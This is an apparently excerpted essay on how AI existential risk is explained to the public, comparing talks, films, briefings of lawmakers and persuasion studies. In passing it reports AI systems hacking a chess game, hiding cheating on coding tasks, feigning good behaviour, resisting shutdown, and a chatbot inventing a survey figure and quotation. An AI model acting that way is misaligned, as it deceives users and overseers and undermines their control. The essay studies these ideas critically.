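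The table compares how the talk and the film treat the seven steps. It is based on *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* and Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, an unofficial transcript of the film.

| Step | TED talk | "AI 2027" film |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One sentence about numbers that engineers nudge until the system works | Developers "grow" a system, rather as people train an animal |
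| Hidden goals | Mentioned, but left for a longer talk | A system may only pretend to behave well, like a job applicant who just wants the money |
| Exceeding humans | Some company will manage it eventually | Several minutes on computing power and on AI that improves AI |
| Orthogonality | Stated without an argument | Stated, with a company as a comparison |
| Instrumental convergence | Missing | One sentence saying that more autonomy helps with any aim, which the plot then shows |
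| Hard to stop | A chess program will beat you, though you can't predict how | People come to depend on the system, and a committee votes to keep it running |
| Competition | Companies are "rushing headlong" | A Chinese rival is two months behind |

Yudkowsky's talk doesn't explain why a machine that is indifferent to people would go to the trouble of killing them, which is the step the neighbour in the first section needed. He predicts a machine that wants nothing people value, and then says it will find ways to kill everyone. His comparison with Stockfish, a leading chess program, explains how a cleverer opponent can win by moves nobody foresaw, but it only helps listeners who already believe there will be a contest. When the host then asked him to describe one or two ways an AI could escape and take control of real-world resources, he first went back to chess.

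Some of his vocabulary is also hard for a general audience. He guesses that AI smarter than humanity is "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away. That means little to anyone who doesn't know that the transformer is the design behind today's language models.

Yudkowsky says twice that he is short of time. He also says he could not refute all the hopeful ideas people bring to the subject, even with 20 minutes and months to prepare. That's true, but he could have explained the missing step without refuting any of them. The supermarket example in the second section covers training, hidden goals, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and takes little more than a minute to read aloud. Yudkowsky used his time for other things, including his own two decades of work and a proposal for an international ban on large training runs that countries would enforce even at the risk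 of war.

This may have been a sensible choice for someone who mainly wanted to raise an alarm. He also made an argument that the seven steps don't include. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. A listener can take this argument seriously without believing any particular forecast.

The film is long enough for its presenter, Aric Floyd, to address some doubts as they come up. When he says that an AI system "wants" something, he immediately adds that he doesn't mean it is conscious, just as he thinks Volkswagen wants less regulation without thinking the company is alive. When the plot reaches an AI that might be deceiving its makers, he mentions real systems that hacked a chess game to win or learned to hide their cheating on coding tasks.

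However, the film doesn't explain where a bad goal could come from until nearly halfway through, when Floyd concedes that the idea may seem to have "come out of nowhere." The film's makers report that the average view lasted only about ten minutes. That average probably combines people who left almost immediately with people who watched to the end, but many viewers must have seen a story about a race to build ever more capable machines and left before learning why those machines might turn on the people who built them. Readers who stop after the first part of Urban's essay miss the same explanation.

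80,000 Hours wanted the film to convey that superintelligence is plausible, that it might come soon, that it might shape the coming decades, and that things are not on track to go well. The makers did not set out to cover every step behind these conclusions, none of which explains how a system could end up with a goal that nobody chose.

In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana and Floyd say they began their channel with a story to attract people who didn't yet know or trust them. They thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk might depend more on viewers' existing trust. It's also plausible that the story needs more trust, because viewers can check an argument step by step but have to take most of a forecast about spies and secret committees on trust. Still, a story is probably better at keeping people watching, which matters because an argument can't persuade viewers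 who have left.

After two films, 80,000 Hours felt it had been "circling around" its central message, and it made a third. This one adapts the invented story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and goes through at least one whole argument for worrying about loss of control. One viewer liked it but said the section on extinction didn't make clear why the AI acted as it did. Another thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether anyone had tested it on one. These are only two comments, but the first is about the AI's motive, which the TED talk also left out.

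### What attention costs

The film about *AI 2027* has had more than 10 million views. The channel's second film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", has had more than 3 million.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work out what such audiences cost. GiveWell compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and the two wanted something similar for YouTube channels about AI safety. They began with the time people spend watching:

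viewer-minutes = views × length of video × share watched

Where a channel did not supply its own data, they assumed the average viewer watches 33% of a video. They counted the makers' unpaid time as a cost, valued at roughly what the makers could earn elsewhere, and subtracted any advertising income. They put the cost of the *AI 2027* film at $126,000, of which about $75,000 was staff time. Ten million views, each lasting a third of the film's 35 minutes, would total about 117 million viewer-minutes, or more than 900 per dollar.

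Not every minute is equally useful, so Abramovitch and Chen multiplied the total by three further numbers:

- **Audience.** A random sample of humanity scores 1. An audience consisting only of the president of the United States might score a billion.
- **Fidelity.** This is how well a video conveys its message, and how much the message matters, compared with an average video by Rob Miles. If you would swap ten minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, it scores 0.1.
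- **Alignment of message.** This runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches the one you would most like to send.

They concluded that a good channel produces about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the world's average income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. None of these comparisons includes the cost of making the video.

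The adjustments can affect the estimates more than the data do. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles got about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar, using a cost extrapolated from three years of grants. They gave his audience a score of 12, which by itself raises the figure to about 380. They chose a high score because they had asked some 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone thought of Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But most of the 50 were people Abramovitch met at a San Francisco venue and a weekly social event, and four worked in AI safety. Their answers may be good evidence that Miles inspires future researchers, but they are weak evidence of how well he explains AI risk to newcomers.

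The maker of another channel, The Inside View, complained that the estimate of viewing time for his short videos was too low by a factor of ten. He also said that his most popular podcasts hold viewers for only 12% of their length, not the assumed 33%. Abramovitch and Chen gave his longer YouTube videos an overall quality score of 0.2, while he gave them 2.7. Makers have reasons to rate their own work highly, but if informed estimates can differ by a factor of 13, the ranking depends heavily on who does the scoring.

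Viewing time doesn't measure understanding. A commenter, Percy, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or did anything differently, so the figures measure only the cost of a view. Of the three adjustments, fidelity comes closest to measuring understanding. But Abramovitch based the fidelity scores largely on watching the videos himself, so the curse of knowledge may have biased them.

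A creator could find out more by asking a few hundred viewers one question after the film, such as why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. This would cost far less than making the film.

People are already using these figures to justify spending. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for paying twenty people to make videos full-time for three months. It calls this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", which is a fair description if the funder wants only attention.

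### A documentary in cinemas

The most prominent film of 2026 on the subject is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the team spent almost three years on it, interviewed more than 40 people and produced about 3,300 pages of transcripts. Roher compared the task to fitting outer space, China or the Bible into 90 minutes. A film of that length could give each interviewee less than three minutes on average, even if it contained only interviews.

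According to Fox News' *'The AI Doc' Review*, the film presents people who expect disaster, then optimists, and finally the heads of AI companies. This shows newcomers that well-informed people disagree, but it makes a chain of seven ideas hard to learn, because each speaker starts from their own assumptions and the viewer has to work out where they differ.

Few people saw the film in cinemas. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) records US takings of about $1.27 million from 786 cinemas, half of it in the opening weekend. At $12 a ticket, that is a little over 100,000 people. The film's reach may have grown a lot since then. *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), from the Center for Humane Technology, whose founders appear in the film, says that hundreds of millions of people can now watch it. The number who have watched it may be far smaller.

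Roher appears in the film as a father-to-be who knows little about AI and wants someone to explain it. This is a clever way to include a newcomer's questions, but Roher can only ask the ones that occurred to him. The Center for Humane Technology offers a discussion guide to use after watching, so viewers can at least ask one another their own questions.

### Asking before explaining

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, explains AI risk to politicians in person. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings she held for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Briefings lasted 45 minutes, and two people from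 ControlAI usually attended.

She estimates that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots for simple tasks. The reason was mainly a lack of staff time, not a lack of ability or interest. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Many of the people she met were glad to be able to ask "silly questions", which few politicians would want to do in public.

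García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky's essay on inferential distance and applies it directly. She avoids the terms "AGI", "frontier systems", "jailbreaking" and even "machine learning". She explains how AI works before bringing up systems that scheme against their developers. She also keeps the pitch simple enough to repeat, because a politician who supports the campaign will have to explain it to colleagues and voters. To do this, she uses the phrase "grown, not built" and explains how training differs from writing code. She first shows listeners who else has signed the CAIS statement, because they want to know why they should believe a stranger.

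The meetings also turned up beliefs that a writer would have had trouble guessing:

- A parliamentarian said that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, because that is what boards are for.
- Some people assumed that a system must be conscious or evil in order to scheme.
- A staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

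Each of these blocks a different step. The remark about recipes concerns whether AI will exceed humans, and explaining hidden goals would not have helped someone who wasn't worried about that. García Martínez found that politicians who had asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, though she doubts this gave them much sense of what more advanced AI could do. In a meeting, an explainer can hand over a laptop and let the person try the same thing.

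The belief that scheming requires consciousness keeps newcomers from accepting instrumental convergence. García Martínez answers that a system can simply work out that doing what its developer wants is not the best way to reach its own long-term goals. This answer doesn't rely on consciousness, but it assumes that the system has long-term goals, which the listener may also doubt. In conversation, she can find out whether she first needs to explain why a system would have such goals.

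The belief about boards is the most interesting of the three because it has nothing to do with computers, so more detail about training would not have changed it. García Martínez says that such assumptions often stay unspoken until they become an obstacle, and that when someone says only "that won't happen", the explainer should ask why. Acton also advises starting with questions, which evidently worked here.

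Her suggested reply works less well. She would ask whether boards always prevent harm perfectly, and most people quickly admit that they don't. But a board doesn't have to be perfect to stop an obvious catastrophe. The parliamentarian needed to hear why directors might not recognise the danger, or why they might carry on if stopping meant losing to a rival. In the *AI 2027* film, a committee votes six to four to keep using a suspect system, with China close behind. That scene addresses this belief more directly than the suggested question does.

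The illusion of transparency persists in conversation. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that an argument is stupid. She watches for when they write something down, and tries out new arguments on staff, who ask more questions and are franker about what they don't understand. She gives most weight to actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or public support for the campaign. These show goodwill better than nodding does, but people can be enthusiastic without understanding, as the man in Yudkowsky's chat channel was.

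People who write about AI policy have not always spoken directly with their audience. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus16 and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus16 held with US congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus16 had been working on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety and wondered how policymakers would react to the ideas. The vast majority of the people Orpheus16 asked in the field had never spoken to congressional staff, and the rest had not discussed AI risk with them, so they would have had to guess what their audience already knew.

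### What a signature shows

About one in three of the politicians García Martínez briefed agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI that March, gives a higher figure of about one in two for the UK lawmakers the group briefs, and says it has more than 110 UK supporters. By then the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries.

lgonza and a co-writer give the fullest assessment so far. They count 125 UK supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and put the success rate at 48.5%, excluding politicians who signed without a meeting or before their meeting began. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so some 47 people presumably signed in other ways.

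Dozens of politicians signed without a briefing, so some of those who signed after one might have done so anyway. Nobody has compared the briefed politicians with a similar group who received only the statement and a covering letter. The briefed politicians also chose to accept the invitation, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. The rise from a third to a half could mean that ControlAI got better at explaining, but it could equally be due to a year of news about AI or to the growing list of names, which makes signing less risky.

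The figures come from ControlAI or from people close to it. lgonza and the co-writer belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose this conflict of interest. They compare the campaign with eight others, including Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. ControlAI has recruited at roughly twice that rate, with about three people working on Parliament and no contacts there at the start. This suggests that ControlAI is good at recruiting, but neither its figures nor the eight comparisons measure what the recruits understood.

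The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A politician can sign all this without being able to explain why a machine would resist its makers, or without being personally convinced that extinction is likely. Trusting experts is a reasonable way to reach a view on a technical subject, but an explainer checking whether an explanation worked should not count that trust as understanding.

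Hansard, the official record of Parliament, may already contain better evidence. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk since the campaign began, and a researcher could check which of the seven steps the briefed members explained in their own words. Members may have spoken from an adviser's notes, so the test would be imperfect, but it would show more than a list of names.

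The American results are harder to interpret. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. According to lgonza and their co-writer, about 1.2 full-time workers briefed 18 members, along with staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in around nine months. Many of these meetings were with staff, who may pass the argument on to the member they work for. The member would then hear it from someone who learned it in a single meeting, and would probably miss any step the staff member didn't fully grasp.

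Conversation also reaches too few people to be a way of explaining AI risk to the general public. At 45 minutes each, 160 meetings with British politicians add up to 120 hours. People have spent more than ten thousand times as long watching the film about *AI 2027*. By Abramovitch and Chen's method, the meetings could still be the better investment, because a politician would score far above 1 for influence.

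### Chatbots

A chatbot might offer something like a conversation at about the cost of a web page. AISafety.info has one that searches a collection of writing on alignment and answers visitors' questions with links to the texts it used. The neighbour could ask it why a machine would care about staying switched on, read the answer, and then ask about anything still unclear.

The visitor still has to ask the questions, though. The parliamentarian who trusted company boards considered the matter settled, so he or she had no question to type. A chatbot that followed Acton's advice would begin by asking what the visitor expects to happen and why. Developers could fairly easily instruct a chatbot to do this, but it would then have to judge which of the visitor's beliefs was the obstacle, which experienced people find hard.

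Experiments on persuasion give some reason to expect that dialogue helps. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 people. Talking with a model changed people's opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than reading a short message written by a model. This may be partly because a conversation has room for more material. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

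Tailoring the conversation to the individual, using things like their background and existing opinions, made little difference. The tailoring did not involve working out which belief prevented someone from following an argument, so this result does not test the idea of finding the missing step.

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. These participants could state their reasons, but someone new to AI risk may be relying on an assumption they have never put into words.

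Both experiments measured changes of opinion, which is a poor test of how well a chatbot explains a disputed subject. A chatbot that doubled a newcomer's worry about extinction might have explained the argument well, or it might have overwhelmed the newcomer with facts. Chatbots also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a worried user and a sceptical one could each leave feeling that they had been right. A more useful experiment would have each participant later explain to another person, without the chatbot, why a delivery system might resist being switched off and where that argument is weakest.

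## Do readers and listeners change their minds?

Most explainers that researchers have tested make people slightly more worried about AI, at least immediately afterward. In these tests, people usually estimate how likely a catastrophe is, read or watch the explainer, and then answer the same question again. This shows whether they agree with the explainer more than before, but not whether they understood it.

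### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarised his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had gathered from colleagues. One was the familiar objection that language models learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

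*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous poll that the audience could answer before and after the event. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies continue developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both polls, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The second time, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

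The median rose by one answer range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each as the answer, so a single step on that part of the scale counts as 20 points. This makes the median's rise, from 50% to 70%, sound much more dramatic.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
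|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person, the only complete newcomer among the 89, had heard nothing about the arguments. The 12-point rise in the top row comes from nine people who each moved up by about one range. The fall among the experts comes from two people and is not statistically significant. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objections. That is possible, but two people could have changed their minds for many other reasons.

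The way the researchers sorted people into these groups is also a problem, because they asked about familiarity only in the second poll. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might decide in hindsight that they had known only "a little" beforehand. That alone would produce some of this pattern.

Part of the rise could also be a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone honestly unsure whether to say 50% or 70% may choose 70% after an hour of listening to a speaker who considers the danger extreme, partly because it seems to be the expected answer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that an anonymous poll reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. They also had the leading roles in the event they were evaluating.

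*Attrition*, the loss of participants between one measurement and the next, distorts a result when the people who leave differ from those who stay. At Harvard, 40 people answered only the first poll. If they left because the talk bored or annoyed them, the 89 who remained will look more persuaded than the whole audience was. If none of the 40 changed their answer, the average rise among all 129 people who took the first poll was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The 40 would have had to fall by 14 points on average to cancel the rise. Attrition may therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

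The bigger limitation is that the audience was self-selected. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people already agreed with the CAIS statement. On a question about extinction, this audience started at 50%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to nearly the same question. These people chose to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their responses are a poor guide to how the neighbour who asks about the off switch would respond.

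Listeners also became more confident in their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who already knew a little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, and therefore as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. That interpretation is generous, because people can be confident without understanding the subject, as the man in Yudkowsky's chat channel was.

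### Asking people how much they changed

A simpler method is to skip the first question and only ask people afterwards whether the text affected them. Wilson did this in *Effective AI Outreach* with 100 Americans, apparently in early 2025. Each person took an average of three minutes to read one of four short texts and answer two questions. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

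These figures depend heavily on the answers Wilson offered. People could say they were less concerned, unchanged, slightly more concerned, moderately more concerned or much more concerned. Three of the five options were increases and only one was a decrease, so someone answering at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, so random answers would average 1.0, compared with the 1.5 his participants averaged.

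Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. He thanks them for putting up with him "talking their ears off about AI risks for months on end", so they knew well what he hoped to find. No control group read an irrelevant text, and nobody stated their level of concern beforehand. People are not especially good at judging how much a text has changed their minds, and they may instead report how alarming it was.

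The four texts scored as follows for concern:

- a story about gradually losing control to AI: 1.88
- a summary of experts' warnings: 1.52
- Cotra's analogy of the eight-year-old with a company: 1.36
- an explanation of literal goals and instrumental convergence: 1.24

With 25 readers for each text, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Wilson says so, but he also interprets a Cohen's *f* of 0.228 as showing that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. Cohen's *f* measures how far the averages for the four texts differ from one another, so it would be zero even if all four had made everybody much more concerned by the same amount.

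Even if the ranking were reliable, it would not show that explaining instrumental convergence is a waste of time. The text in last place says that an AI designing a power plant would try to avoid being turned off "not because it wants to live, but to succeed at its assigned goal." A reader may have learned from this the step the neighbour lacked and still found it less frightening than a story, but Wilson didn't ask any question that would show whether this happened.

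Ratings collected by a chatbot have similar problems. MikhailSamin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, describes a bot that answers people's objections to AI risk and then asks how helpful the reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The median of the first 24 ratings was 5. The scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion, but a reply can be very helpful without changing anyone's mind. Some people gave zero because they were already convinced, while a couple of AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, though they presumably had not changed their minds either. MikhailSamin worries most that the people who rate replies are not typical of the bot's users.

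A commenter on the post found that the bot had cited a survey figure and a quotation that do not exist. MikhailSamin replied that most conversations are about the arguments and that the bot rarely discusses surveys. That may be true, but a false reply can score as high as a true one when people rate how much it changed their minds.

### An argument about music

AI Impacts came closest to testing whether the argument itself changes people's minds. In 2024 it polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the arguments were AI Impacts' arguments for existential risk. The eleventh was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as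 an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If arguments had no effect and people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a gap that large between raisers and lowerers about one time in 15. Excluding the control, the arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points.

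People found the argument about music more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments. It ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments. AI Impacts calls this a bit of a blow to the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise.

Part of it has a less depressing explanation. AI probably will contribute to music production, so someone asked how compelling the argument is could reasonably rate it highly without thinking that music threatens humanity. The music argument's poor score on the other measure is consistent with this. Still, one might expect readers who noticed that the argument had nothing to do with danger to rate it badly, and apparently few did.

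The music argument is a better control than it looks. Suppose the average change among people who read an explainer has three parts:

change = persuasion + demand effect + drift

Drift is the change in people's answers that comes from answering a question twice, for example because they think harder the second time. A control group drifts too, so subtracting its change removes drift from the result. But if the control group reads something obviously unrelated, its members have no reason to think the researcher wants a higher number, and the demand effect stays in the result. AI Impacts told all its participants that they were about to read an argument that AI might be dangerous. They all had the same hint about what the researchers expected, so any difference between the effects of a real argument and the one about music is more likely to be persuasion.

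The poll also showed that such estimates are unsteady. Participants either typed a number, clicked a range, or moved a slider. Those who used the slider changed their estimates much more, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking is a rough guide. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as some people using AI to create a future that others would hate, or AI spreading dangerous technologies. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent came next, and the argument from expert opinion came last. A commenter on AI Impacts' post suggests a simple explanation. The expert opinion argument included a 5% chance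 of extinction, while participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. People may have moved towards the experts' figure, which for most of them meant lowering their estimate. That would be a sensible response to the information, but it would count as a failure in a study that measures success only by higher estimates.

### When people see the objections too

In its first, small round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and estimates fell. Among people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

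Some of these objections are mild. For example, in its published version of the argument about competition, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* says that it isn't clear which way AI will push the world's many competitive situations. Yet a list of such objections seems to have reversed the effect of the argument above it.

However, AI Impacts did not randomly assign people within one poll to see or not see the counterarguments, and only 40 people saw them. The layout may also matter, because the counterarguments came last and had no replies. One commenter suggested following each with a response, which might cancel the effect or might just give the worried side the advantage of coming last.

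A writer who wanted only to raise readers' estimates of AI risk would leave out the objections, but newcomers will eventually hear them, perhaps from someone who accuses the writer of hiding them. If readers lower their estimates after reading both sides, that isn't evidence that they failed to follow the argument. They may understand it and its weaknesses better than people who read only one side.

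At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark in the opening vote. Munk Debates (2023), which held the event, reports that 3% had changed their opinions by the end, and the headline it quotes suggests that they moved towards LeCun and Mitchell.

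Other people may still have learned something. If the 3% is the difference between two votes, it could leave out people whose switches in opposite directions cancelled out. Someone who went from near certainty to mild agreement would have voted the same way both times. But the result fits AI Impacts' finding that an argument seems much less persuasive once somebody answers it.

### News stories, before and after ChatGPT

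The largest early test of ordinary media is now mostly of historical interest. Alexia Georgiadis ran it for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, and collected her data in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online and surveyed them in ten groups of 50. Each group saw one article or video, such as a Vox article of about 500 words or a clip in which Elon Musk says he tried to warn people.

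The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports that people's average estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they saw an article or video. Videos had a larger effect than articles. Georgiadis also asked people to name three events that could cause extinction, and on average 40% named AI for the first time or ranked it higher after seeing the article or video.

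Some increase in the number of people naming AI was to be expected, because they had just watched or read something about AI destroying humanity and were then asked what might destroy humanity. Many may have named AI because it was on their minds. Georgiadis had no comparison group that saw an unrelated item, so we can't tell how much of the change came from this or from demand effects. Georgiadis also did not check how long the effect lasted.

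Her way of counting individuals adds another bias. She counted a person as affected if their estimate went up, and as unaffected if it stayed the same or went down. By that rule, AI Impacts' main poll would show that arguments affected 20% of people, and the 15% who moved down would disappear into the unaffected group. (The averages do include people whose estimates fell.)

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven news items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that concern rose least after a Fox News video, by 0.7 points, and most after items from *The Economist* and CNN, by 1.5 points. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimate of the probability of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item.

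The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, since participants trusted Fox News least. But a commenter on the Observatory's earlier summary points out that people recruited through Prolific, the website used in both studies, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Fox News might do much better among its own viewers. The seven items also differed in more than their publisher, so the ranking cannot show how much trust contributed.

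The most reliable figure may be the share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any articles, which was 6.9% in December and 12.3% in April. The samples differed, because the first included Dutch people, but a few months of news about ChatGPT had perhaps nearly doubled the share of people who thought of AI without help. Either study is therefore a weak guide to how the same articles would affect people in 2026.

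### Four essays and a placebo

Alexander's 2016 comparison of essays on his blog is the oldest of these experiments and still the best designed, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newcomers. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he especially invited people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid. He assigned each person an essay based on the last digit of their birth date. Eight of the ten digits led to one of four essays on AI risk, including the first part of Urban's and a draft of Alexander's own FAQ. The other two led to a placebo, an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation.

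Assigning essays by birth date is nearly as good as assigning them randomly, since birth dates are unrelated to how much people worry about AI. It also let Alexander tell a month later which essay people had read, even if they had forgotten.

Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Readers of the four essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the essays' effects did not differ significantly from one another. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. So a fixed sequence and a list of questions did about equally well, at least on this measure and with these readers.

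Slate Star Codex also gives the ratings for separate parts of the argument, from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that … | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
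| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Alexander concluded that the weak links in the argument were the claims that human-level AI will arrive this century and that it will then improve very fast. The score for the first claim is now out of date.

The essays focused on different steps, but Alexander found little sign that each essay raised the ratings for the steps it covered. He suggests that people who became more worried overall may have raised every answer a little, though the data were too noisy to be sure. If he is right, even these ratings reflect a general change of mood more than which steps people had learned.

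People who give the risk high ratings are not always very concerned about it. One reader found four people in the data who gave the highest possible score to human-level AI arriving this century, to its being hostile and to its winning, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Other commenters guessed that these four believed either that nothing could be done or that clever people were already dealing with the problem.

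Alexander tried to control for demand effects by asking only about half the participants for their views beforehand, so that the rest had no earlier number to raise. The two halves gave similar results. A commenter objected that readers could probably tell whether their essay was trying to persuade them, and that they liked the writer who was asking. The commenter wondered whether the result would hold up "if someone less beloved than you tried to run it". Leaving out the first question doesn't solve this problem, because readers can still give the answer they think Alexander wants without having an earlier one to raise. The placebo essay doesn't solve it either, because it was about simulations and gave readers no reason to be agreeable about AI.

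Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 2,347 took the follow-up a month later, a loss of more than a third. Another commenter asked whether this attrition could explain the whole result. It can't explain the initial rise in concern, which Alexander measured within the first survey, but it makes the estimate of how much of that rise lasted less certain. If everyone who dropped out had returned to their original level of concern, only about 43% of the rise would have lasted, instead of two-thirds.

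About 1,000 participants, or 38%, had only a little familiarity with the subject. Alexander says that their minds changed no more than other people's, but their scores rose by 0.8 points, compared with an average of 0.5. If both averages cover the same sort of readers, everyone else's scores must have risen by only about 0.3. This matches the pattern at Harvard. Two studies ten years apart, both with volunteers who liked the speaker or writer enough to take part, are weak evidence, but in both, people who knew less changed their minds more.

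### Testing whether anyone understood

One of Alexander's readers, PGD, had trouble with the questions because he did not know what "intelligent" meant in them. He found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine superintelligent if all it wanted was paperclips. He said the essay had done little to bridge the gap between his assumptions and its own. Another reader explained that such a machine would spend most of its time on things like manufacturing, commerce and psychology, because it would need them to get its paperclips. PGD said this helped, but then asked why anyone would build a superintelligence to make paperclips when an automated factory would do the job better.

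PGD learned more from that short exchange than from the essay. He understood most of the idea of instrumental convergence and had moved on to an objection he could not have raised without it. His concern about AI may not have changed, in which case the survey would have shown no effect.

None of these studies would have noticed what happened to him:

| Study | Comparison group | Follow-up | What it recorded about understanding |
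|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | None | None | Nothing |
| Wilson | Three other texts on AI risk | None | Nothing |
| AI Impacts | An argument about music | None | Whether people said they understood |
| Existential Risk Observatory | None | None | Nothing |
| Slate Star Codex | An unrelated essay | One month | Agreement with separate steps |

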